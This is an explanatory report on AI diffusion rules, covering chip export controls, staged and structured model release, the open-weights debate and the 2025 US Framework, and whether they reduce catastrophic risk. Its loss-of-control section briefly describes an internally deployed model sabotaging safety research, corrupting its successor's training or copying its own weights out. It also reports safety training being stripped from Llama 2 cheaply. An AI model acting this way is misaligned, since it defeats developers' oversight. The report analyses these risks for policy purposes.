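# AI diffusion rules: limits on the spread and use of advanced AI, and whether they reduce catastrophic risk

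## What diffusion rules limit, and the dangers they are meant to reduce

A diffusion rule is any rule that limits who can obtain advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or how fast it comes into use. Examples include export controls on computer chips, conditions on the release of a model, and bans on chatbots in particular settings. Governments write most of these rules, but a company also imposes one when it offers its strongest model only to chosen customers. The phrase "the AI diffusion rule" often refers to one such rule, the US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025.

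In this debate, "diffusion" can mean either the spread of AI capabilities to more companies, countries or groups, or the adoption of AI by people, firms and public bodies for their own work. A licence requirement for advanced chips limits spread. The manufacturer must ask the government before shipping to a foreign buyer, and the government can refuse in order to keep certain buyers from acquiring the means to build the strongest systems. A school district that forbids pupils to use chatbots limits adoption, but the companies that build the chatbots continue to improve them, and rival companies and countries have the same capabilities as before.

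Spread and adoption often don't happen together. A country can rent AI from abroad and use it in every office without being able to build any, and a laboratory can hold an extremely capable model that almost nobody uses. A defence official and a teachers' union may both want to "slow the diffusion of AI" but support entirely different policies, because the official may mean spread and the union adoption.

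In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) makes a related distinction between the domestic use of AI, which governments already regulate, and the development of more capable models, which he thinks no country can hold back alone. He also observes that Americans who oppose AI overwhelmingly object to its energy demand and its use in hiring, policing and the media, not to the country's place at the frontier. Slowing development is a separate policy, called pacing, for which proposals appeared between July and December 2026.

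### The life of a model

We can follow a single frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, from the chip factory to the office.

Developers build an advanced AI model by training it. They run huge quantities of text, images and other data through a network of simple calculating units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units to reduce the network's errors. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The main phase of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

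Inference, which is running a finished model to produce answers or actions, can take far fewer chips than training. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running thousands of copies at once still takes a lot of hardware, so a chip shortage limits how much work someone who has a model can get out of it, but does not stop them from running it.

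Chips are the earliest point at which a government can act, and in some ways the easiest. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a supply chain with very few firms: Nvidia holds 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading factories use. Chips are also easier to control than files, which anyone can copy, because a chip working at full capacity for one user is unavailable to everyone else. The drawback is that a licence officer cannot tell the chips that will model the climate from the chips that will help design a weapon, so refusing a licence blocks both uses.

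There is dispute over how much a government can detect from outside. Curl and Rozenshtein consider large training runs detectable because they need power-hungry data centres, some of them visible to satellites. Koonin thinks AI has no such signature, because training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast. Both views are probably right about different things, since an inspector can find a large building and estimate how many chips are in it, but it is much harder to know what those chips are computing. Rules based on the number of chips should therefore be easier to enforce than rules based on what the chips do.

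After training, the developer's staff begin to use the model. This is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that this stage usually lasts weeks or months before any release. It reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before release, and that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and the system may have permission to write code or launch training runs. One growing use is automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems.

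Diffusion rules have little effect while developers use an AI system only internally, because it has not yet spread. However, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and New York's similar RAISE Act require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans.

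A developer can release a model through an app, through an application programming interface (API) that lets customers' software send requests to the model, or by publishing the weights. With an app or API, the developer keeps the weights and can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers. If the weights are published, anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it to drop its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. A rule about access to a closed model works only briefly if an open model of the same ability follows within the year.

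Rivals can also gain a model's capabilities when its developer publishes nothing. A thief might copy the weights, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed case up to December 2025. A competitor can also use distillation as an ordinary customer, training its own model on a stronger model's outputs to gain part of that model's ability. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it helps followers catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

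Then there is the falling cost of training. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance of a model as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money spent on computing, f_h converts money into calculations (better chips raise it) and f_a converts calculations into performance (better algorithms raise it). Both functions improve over time, with two results. A given performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it, which they call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders stay ahead and usually meet new capabilities first. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

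In these terms, a chip control worsens f_h for the countries it targets and does not change f_a, so we can roughly estimate how long it delays them. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power, the same algorithms, and no prospect of more chips would reach the leader's present level in about two years at the slow end of that range and in under seven months at the fast end. The leader would have advanced further by then, which matters a great deal in a contest between states but is no reassurance if the capability is designing a pathogen.

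Adoption comes last, when hospitals, banks, schools and ministries start using the model. A rule on adoption can forbid specific uses and allow the rest, which a chip control cannot do. But someone has to monitor those uses, and Curl and Rozenshtein note that the law struggles to reach foreign adversaries and anonymous users at this stage, which is part of the appeal of controlling chips.

### Four dangers

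Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of essential systems. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Statutes define these terms differently. California's act sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and one bad cyberattack could meet it. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) quotes a US act of 2022 that reserves "existential" for human extinction, which leaves out a future in which people survive but have no say in it. A law can therefore reduce catastrophic risk as it defines the term without affecting the risk of extinction.

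Limits on the spread of AI are best suited to reducing misuse by outsiders. A terrorist or criminal needs access to a capable model, which has to come through release, theft or imitation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned in April 2026 that AI's improving performance at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Such an attacker needs only one working copy, so it makes little difference how quickly the rest of society adopts AI. Delay can help because the first developers to find a dangerous capability have time before others acquire it, and defenders can use that time to patch software or prepare countermeasures. Pilz and colleagues add that in fields such as biotechnology, attackers may keep the advantage even against defenders with better models.

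It is less clear how far diffusion rules can reduce the risk of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It names three conditions: the system has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them against human intentions, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity to do so. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think outcomes as bad as extinction are possible. Deployment inside the developer's own company can provide the opportunity. Delaney and colleagues describe how a model used there might sabotage safety research, corrupt the training of its successor or copy its own weights outside the company. Limits on customers would not prevent this, because no customer is involved.

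Humans could also lose control of AI more slowly. In what the report calls passive loss of control, people rely so widely on AI for important decisions that human control wears away, without any system breaking out. This danger depends on adoption. Adoption can also matter in the faster scenario, because a system with authority over a power grid or a bank's payments can do more damage than one that only answers questions. Limits on use are therefore relevant to loss of control, since they can affect how much people depend on AI and how much power they give it, but they don't cover what happens inside the laboratory.

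A powerful model can lead to conflict between states or concentrate power as soon as training ends, because a government or company can use it for intelligence, cyber operations or weapons without releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the concentration of power within laboratories, and misuse by their insiders, among the risks of internal deployment. Keeping a capability from a hostile state may prevent its use in a war, but it also means that fewer actors have the capability and fewer can resist those who do. Which effect is larger depends on who the holders are and what constrains them, so it cannot be determined by counting chips.

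Economic disruption, by contrast, mostly depends on adoption. Workers lose jobs to AI only when employers use it, so limits on use address the cause directly. They also directly limit the economic gains. Curl and Rozenshtein remark that the worst case for jobs might also be the best case for growth, since systems able to replace that many workers would be very productive. Lost jobs and wider inequality can do great harm, but they would be catastrophic in the sense above only if they led to something else, such as the collapse of essential services or a seizure of power.

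### A test for any rule

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the path to harm in five steps: someone develops a capability, it becomes available to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Society can intervene before each step. Staged release and API-only access limit availability, while training staff to spot fraudulent emails makes an attack less likely to succeed. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some cases of loss of control may not involve a user.

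Any diffusion rule can therefore reduce a danger only if it acts on a stage that the danger must pass through, or changes what happens at such a stage. Closing one company's model to the public, for example, does little against misuse if people can bypass that restriction by using an open-weight model that does the same job. A rule at one stage may also indirectly change the money, time or incentives at another, but anyone who claims such an effect should explain how it works and how large it is.

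Licensing chip exports can limit a rival state's training programme, which needs many chips. It does not stop a small group from running a downloaded model on a handful of chips. It affects the risk of losing control of AI inside the exporting country's own laboratories only indirectly, and could raise or lower that risk. A longer lead gives those laboratories time to be careful, but they may use it to develop AI faster instead.

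The school ban limits the use of AI in classrooms, where it can prevent real harms, such as pupils letting a chatbot do their thinking. It does not restrict training, internal deployment or the spread of weights. It could reduce catastrophic risk only by cutting developers' revenue, probably by too little to slow them, or by preventing habits of dependence that might build up over a generation.

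## 2019 to 2024: withheld models, chip controls and the first calls for a pause

In February 2019 the research laboratory OpenAI set the first widely debated limit on access to a language model, its own GPT-2. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue an opening passage for a page or more, though good results usually took a few tries and it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would publish only a much smaller version and withhold the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. Its staff feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abusive posts.

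*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed. OpenAI published versions with 124 million parameters (individual weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. The company hoped the nine months would let researchers study the smaller versions before the larger ones came out, and let the public grow more sceptical of what it reads. It knew that staging the release would only delay the model's spread, because other researchers could rebuild it. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible.

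OpenAI reported its findings when it released the full GPT-2 model, on 5 November according to Synced (2019). Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the previous version's 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but a detector with that rate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags if few posts are machine-written. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and that the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong.

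OpenAI also found no strong evidence of misuse, but this hardly shows that the staged release worked. Its staff watched public forums, where the people who talked about misusing GPT-2 showed little technical skill. State-backed groups had more skill and were much harder to observe. GPT-2 may also have been too weak to be worth misusing, in which case a full release in February would have done no harm either. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned the fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as a rehearsal, saying that researchers would one day have to handle far more dangerous systems and needed precedents.

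### Structured access

A staged release still ends with the weights available to everyone. In 2020, OpenAI instead kept GPT-3 on its own servers, and customers sent text to it through an API. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, turned this practice into a general proposal in *Structured access* (2022), under which people can use a model without having a copy of it. He classed GPT-2's release as selective disclosure, because OpenAI chose which information to hand over and when.

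The developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls limit what people may do with the model, as when OpenAI's terms for GPT-3 forbade targeted political advertising. Modification controls stop users from getting round those limits by altering the model or reverse-engineering it. Both are far easier to apply on the developer's servers than on a customer's computer.

In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connected the proposal to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, nobody can undo them. A developer who discovers serious harm can still restrict or withdraw a hosted service. He also wanted outside researchers to have deeper access than ordinary customers, including to earlier checkpoints of the model, so that safety research would not depend on open release.

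One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer, who decides what others may do with the technology. Shevlane suggested handing such decisions to a neutral third party, and eventually to governments. Companies kept them instead, including when they introduced tiers of access for their strongest models in 2026. Structured access also fails if the weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) the weights leaked 12 days later.

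OpenAI and Shevlane worried mainly about what outsiders would do with a finished model, while the US government was more concerned with who could build one.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for such exports, and officials would presume that most applications should fail. A chip fell under the control if it met both of these conditions:

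r ≥ 600 and n × b ≥ 4,800,

where r is the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, in gigabytes per second, n is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, and b is the length of each operation in bits. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800. The data rate matters because the chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results.

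The government also tried to keep China from making such chips itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists new licence requirements for equipment going to Chinese factories that make logic chips at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or below, and for Americans who help such factories. The controls also covered certain chips made abroad with US technology, which Chinese companies could otherwise have ordered from Taiwan.

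Chipmakers could avoid the chip control by designing chips that failed either condition. Nvidia sold China two modified chips, the A800 and H800, with data rates below the 600-gigabyte threshold, according to Fortune (2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this was legal. Analysts at SemiAnalysis judged the modified chips nearly as good as the originals in real AI work and reported that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. In its first year, the control on chip sales therefore did much less to limit Chinese AI training than its text suggested.

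In October 2023 the government dropped the data-rate condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence for any data-centre chip that scored at least 4,800, however slowly it communicated. A chip that scored at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with three small ones scoring 1,600 each. For somewhat weaker chips, exporters to China had to notify the government, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

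The revision also reached beyond China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes a presumption of denial for licences to export to Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Exports to certain other countries also needed licences, which officials would normally grant, and this requirement let them see where the chips were going. Companies with headquarters in an embargoed country needed a licence wherever they took delivery, because Chinese firms had been buying through foreign subsidiaries. Chinese firms were also using chips in data centres abroad, but the government only asked for comments on the renting of computing power from cloud providers.

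Officials gave military reasons for both rules. In 2022 they cited the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, faster military decisions, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. In 2023 they also named frontier AI models, citing uses such as target recognition and cyberattacks. They applied the controls to all of China because its policy of "military-civil fusion" made it hard to tell civilian buyers from military ones. The controls also had a broader strategic aim. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, named computing as one of the three families of technology that would matter most over the coming decade. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

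These reasons for keeping a capability from a rival state rest on the assumption that the capability works as its owner intends. An AI system that its own developer cannot control is a different danger, and American laboratories, whose access to chips was not restricted, could create one.

### A pause in training, and a threshold for reporting

That danger was central to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

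The signatories asked for no limit on the use of existing models, and looked forward to an "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the benefits of those models while society adapted to them. They wanted laboratories to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The chip controls had restricted foreign buyers but not American developers, whereas the signatories asked the leading developers, most of them American, to restrain themselves.

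The signatories worried about propaganda, the automation of jobs, and the loss of control of civilisation. A pause in training would have left much of the first two problems in place, because GPT-4 could already write propaganda and employers could already use it to replace some workers. A pause was better suited to addressing the risk of losing control, to the extent that this risk depends on capabilities that no system yet had.

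Critics attacked the proposal from opposite sides. Some saw fears of superhuman AI as a distraction from harms that AI companies were already causing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the risk of extinction from AI for two decades, argued in *Time* that six months was far too short and that large training runs should stop indefinitely and worldwide. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving during a pause, so developers could quickly make up some of the lost ground once it ended. How much this matters depends on what they learn about safety in the meantime, which was never tested because no leading laboratory paused.

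President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 instead required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

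Unlike the chip controls, this requirement applied to American developers while they were still training a model. The order's definition of a dangerous model mentioned help with biological and other weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control through deception. But a company could continue a training run once it had reported it. The threshold was also high for its time. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Because algorithms keep improving, developers would also be able to train increasingly capable models without reaching a fixed threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

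### The consultation on open weights

None of these measures stopped a company from giving its model away. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. In July Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to consult on models with published weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected more than 300 comments in early 2024.

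Advocates of restriction argued that developers cannot take back weights once they publish them, and that users can cheaply remove the safeguards. *BadLlama* (Gade and colleagues, 2023) described stripping the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) argued that some models might soon be too dangerous to publish, and that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways.

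Defenders of openness replied that published weights let independent researchers examine a model, small firms build on it, and hospitals run it without sending patients' records to another company. They argued that published weights also prevent a few developers from controlling the whole technology, which was the worry about structured access. A US restriction would not bind foreign developers, whose models might replace American ones.

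Much of the disagreement was about marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* as how much more harm people can do with an open model than with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. There was little evidence on this. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in the viability of the plans. This was reassuring about the models of 2023, but it could not show whether stronger models would make a difference.

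In July 2024 the NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. This approach is sensible if warning signs appear before a dangerous model is released, but much less so if the release itself is the first sign.

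At the end of 2024, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, but it could freely download Meta's best model and rent restricted chips in a third country. The United States had never required a licence to export a frontier model's weights, or limited how many AI chips most friendly countries could buy. Nobody knew whether those countries would accept such limits, or whether officials could keep track of model weights. The Biden administration tried to impose both controls in a single worldwide regulation, the 2025 Framework, a week before it left office.

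## January 2025: the US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion

On 13 January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended its controls on advanced AI chips to the whole world and introduced the first US control on exports of model weights. The rule gave exporters until 15 May to comply and data centres until January 2026 to meet the main security conditions. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, told its officials not to enforce it. Exporters therefore never had to follow most of it. If the rule had lasted, the US government would have decided how much AI computing power most of the world's countries could buy.

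### Three groups of countries

The regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. BIS kept its 2023 definition of an advanced chip. Much of the rule's effect depended on its exceptions, which were based on where the buyer was and where its parent company had its headquarters.

Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories needed no licence if their parent companies were also from this group or from the United States. The 18 were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Each buyer had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group without permission, and not to rent them to such companies to train the most advanced models.

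At the other extreme, BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the 22 embargoed countries. The list in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti and Zimbabwe. The framework treated a Chinese company's data centre as Chinese even if it was in Malaysia.

All other countries were in a middle group of more than 100, including India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The European Union was split, with 10 of its 27 members in the top group and the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, in the middle group.

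BIS included friendly countries because a chip sold there could end up in China, or a Chinese customer could use it remotely. Under the earlier controls, a dealer could ship thousands of chips to Poland without a licence. A worldwide licence requirement would have given BIS a record of most large shipments outside the top group and a chance to refuse them.

### From processing performance to numbers of chips

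BIS set its limits for the middle group in total processing performance (TPP), the n × b score from the earlier chip controls. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. If a chip can perform operations of several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits it performs about twice as many operations, so the score is the same. A shipment's TPP is the total for all its chips.

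Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. In H100s this is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips.

Officials would apply a presumption of approval to lic­ences up to that total and refuse them beyond it. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards the total. A country's allocation could double if its government gave the United States certain assurances.

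There was also an exception for small orders. Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 chips.

Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes that these chips did not count towards the national allocation. The exception spared universities, hospitals and small firms the wait for a licence, but it also left an opening for smugglers. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so one firm could not multiply its quota by setting up subsidiaries. However, 30 unrelated buyers could together have imported 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the country's three-year allocation. BIS would have had some warning, since sellers had to report any shipment above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) in advance and submit a signed statement from the buyer.

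A country that put all 49,900 chips of its allocation in one data centre and ran them at 40% of full speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, would perform 10^26 operations in just under two months. That was the threshold at which BIS began to control a model's weights. A single buyer with 1,700 chips, the small-order limit, would need almost five years. The national allocation would therefore not have stopped a determined government from reaching the frontier of early 2025, though the small-order limit would have kept a lone buyer away from it.

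A country with this allocation would have fallen behind later. The AI developer Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that American laboratories' training computation was growing fivefold each year. After three more years at that rate, the largest training runs would have been 125 times bigger, and one of them would have taken the same 49,900 chips about 20 years. Newer chips would not have helped much, because the allocation was fixed in TPP and a faster chip used up more of it.

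BIS gave every country in the middle group the same allocation regardless of its size. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's commentary, criticizes the identical limits for India and the Solomon Islands and predicts a compliance nightmare. The allocation came to about one H100 for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 16 Solomon Islanders. A uniform ceiling makes some sense if the danger is that one actor will assemble a very large cluster, since the cluster is equally dangerous in a small country, but it makes no sense as a way to share out computing power for hospitals and businesses.

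### Trusted data centres

A large buyer could avoid the national allocation by becoming a validated end user, a company that BIS had vetted in advance. BIS offered two kinds of authorisation for data centres.

Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a universal authorisation, which would let them build data centres in any country outside the embargoed group without a licence for each shipment. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the top group and put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. For example, a US cloud company with a million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as India, and would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

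Companies from the middle group could apply for a national authorisation, which covered one country at a time and required an arrangement between that country's government and the US government. The authorisation's ceiling rose every quarter at first, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that chips for either kind of validated end user did not count against the host country's allocation.

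The last column below uses Nvidia's newer GB200, which Anthropic lists at 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 40,000.

| Limit for the middle group | TPP (millions) | H100 chips | GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 670 |
| National allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 19,750 |
| National allocation with government assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 | 39,500 |
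| One national validated end user, start of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 15,800 |
| One national validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 126,600 |

By 2027 a single validated company could have held more than six times as many chips in a country as all the ordinary licensed buyers there combined. The national allocation therefore mainly limited buyers that had not accepted American supervision, and anyone planning a very large data centre had a strong reason to accept it.

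A validated company had to meet the US government's standard for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and sites needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes. Companies had to track chips in transit, fit mechanisms to detect tampering, report their chip inventories twice a year and vet staff for ties to embargoed governments. An applicant for a national authorisation also had to explain how it could prove that its chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing signals between them and nearby secure servers.

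Some conditions required companies to store the weights of controlled models on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection that gave access to them. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company had to restrict it to a well-defined interface, such as one for sending queries. These measures address theft, which a licence requirement alone cannot do because thieves would ignore it. They were probably the most useful part of the Framework for reducing the risk that a hostile state or criminal group obtains a frontier model without its safeguards.

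BIS also restricted what validated companies could do with the chips. They could not train a controlled model outside the top group, or rent out chips for a customer from outside it to train one. They could adapt such a model if this took no more than 25% of the computation used in its original training. They also had to make sure that their chips did not support censorship, unlawful surveillance or other abuses of human rights. BIS did not otherwise restrict use. Companies could still sell access to models through an API, including to customers in countries such as Brazil, and rent out chips for inference. BIS stated in the regulation that it would prohibit this only if it placed the same restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

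### The control on model weights

BIS controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. American and allied companies could move these weights between their own sites in most countries if the sites met the security conditions. Officials would review licence applications for recipients from anywhere else, including the whole middle group, with a presumption of denial.

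The threshold could also rise. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains, BIS exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they exceeded 10^26 operations. If C is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable, on widely used benchmarks, as the best published one, the control began at

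max(10^26, C).

If a company had published a model as good as one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would immediately have stopped covering every closed model trained with less than that. This was true no matter who published the model, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened an American export control by publishing a strong one.

There were several reasons to leave out open-weight models. US export law generally does not cover published information, and once anyone can download a file, officials have no shipment to license. Six months earlier, the NTIA had advised against restricting open weights. Stopping a company from selling a closed model abroad would also achieve little if the buyer could download one just as good. The moving threshold followed from the same reasoning. It meant that the control protected a closed model only while that model stayed ahead of the open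 ones, probably for less than a year given how closely they follow.

Under the exemption, a developer could have published its weights for everyone, including the Chinese army, without a licence, but it would almost certainly have been refused a licence to give them to a single company in Brazil. The Framework also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies produced abroad if they had trained the model on controlled American chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this would push countries in the middle group towards open models, because published weights were free from US control. A rule meant to slow the spread of frontier models could therefore have encouraged developers to release them in the form that spreads most easily.

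The control offered limited protection against misuse by outsiders. It covered the closed models that are most useful to an attacker, and it gave developers a legal reason to guard them abroad. It did nothing about attackers who used an open model, or who used prompts to get help from a closed one through its ordinary interface. It also fitted poorly with BIS's own warning that models trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons. Such specialised models have needed far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and the Framework lacked the executive order's lower threshold for biological models.

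### The dangers that BIS named

To justify the Framework, BIS cited US intelligence agencies and wrote that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, and aid human rights violations such as mass surveillance. It also cited a Department of Homeland Security report that found AI could help states and other groups develop weapons of mass destruction.

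At least two of these dangers, biological weapons and large cyberattacks, could be catastrophic, so the Framework aimed at more than commercial advantage. But in all four cases, the harm comes from a person or government that uses AI for a bad purpose. The list omits unemployment and loss of control, even though the 2023 executive order had included the evasion of human control in its definition of a dangerous model. BIS expected AI to improve healthcare, education and food supplies, provided that trustworthy organisations ran it under secure conditions.

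The chip limits addressed some of the named dangers better than others. They were well suited to limiting military and intelligence programmes and mass surveillance, because a state needs a great many chips, for both training and inference, to use AI across its armed forces or to monitor its population. A non-expert who wants help with a pathogen needs only a model and perhaps a handful of chips, far below even the small-order limit. The Framework's security conditions and its control on model weights were more relevant to that person, but neither applied to published models.

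### Access as leverage

BIS also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and technology. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says the rule was meant to limit what adversaries could obtain for building advanced AI, and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The requirements to hold 75% of computing power in the top group and half at home directly served the second purpose. They would have applied even to a company whose foreign data centres were perfectly secure.

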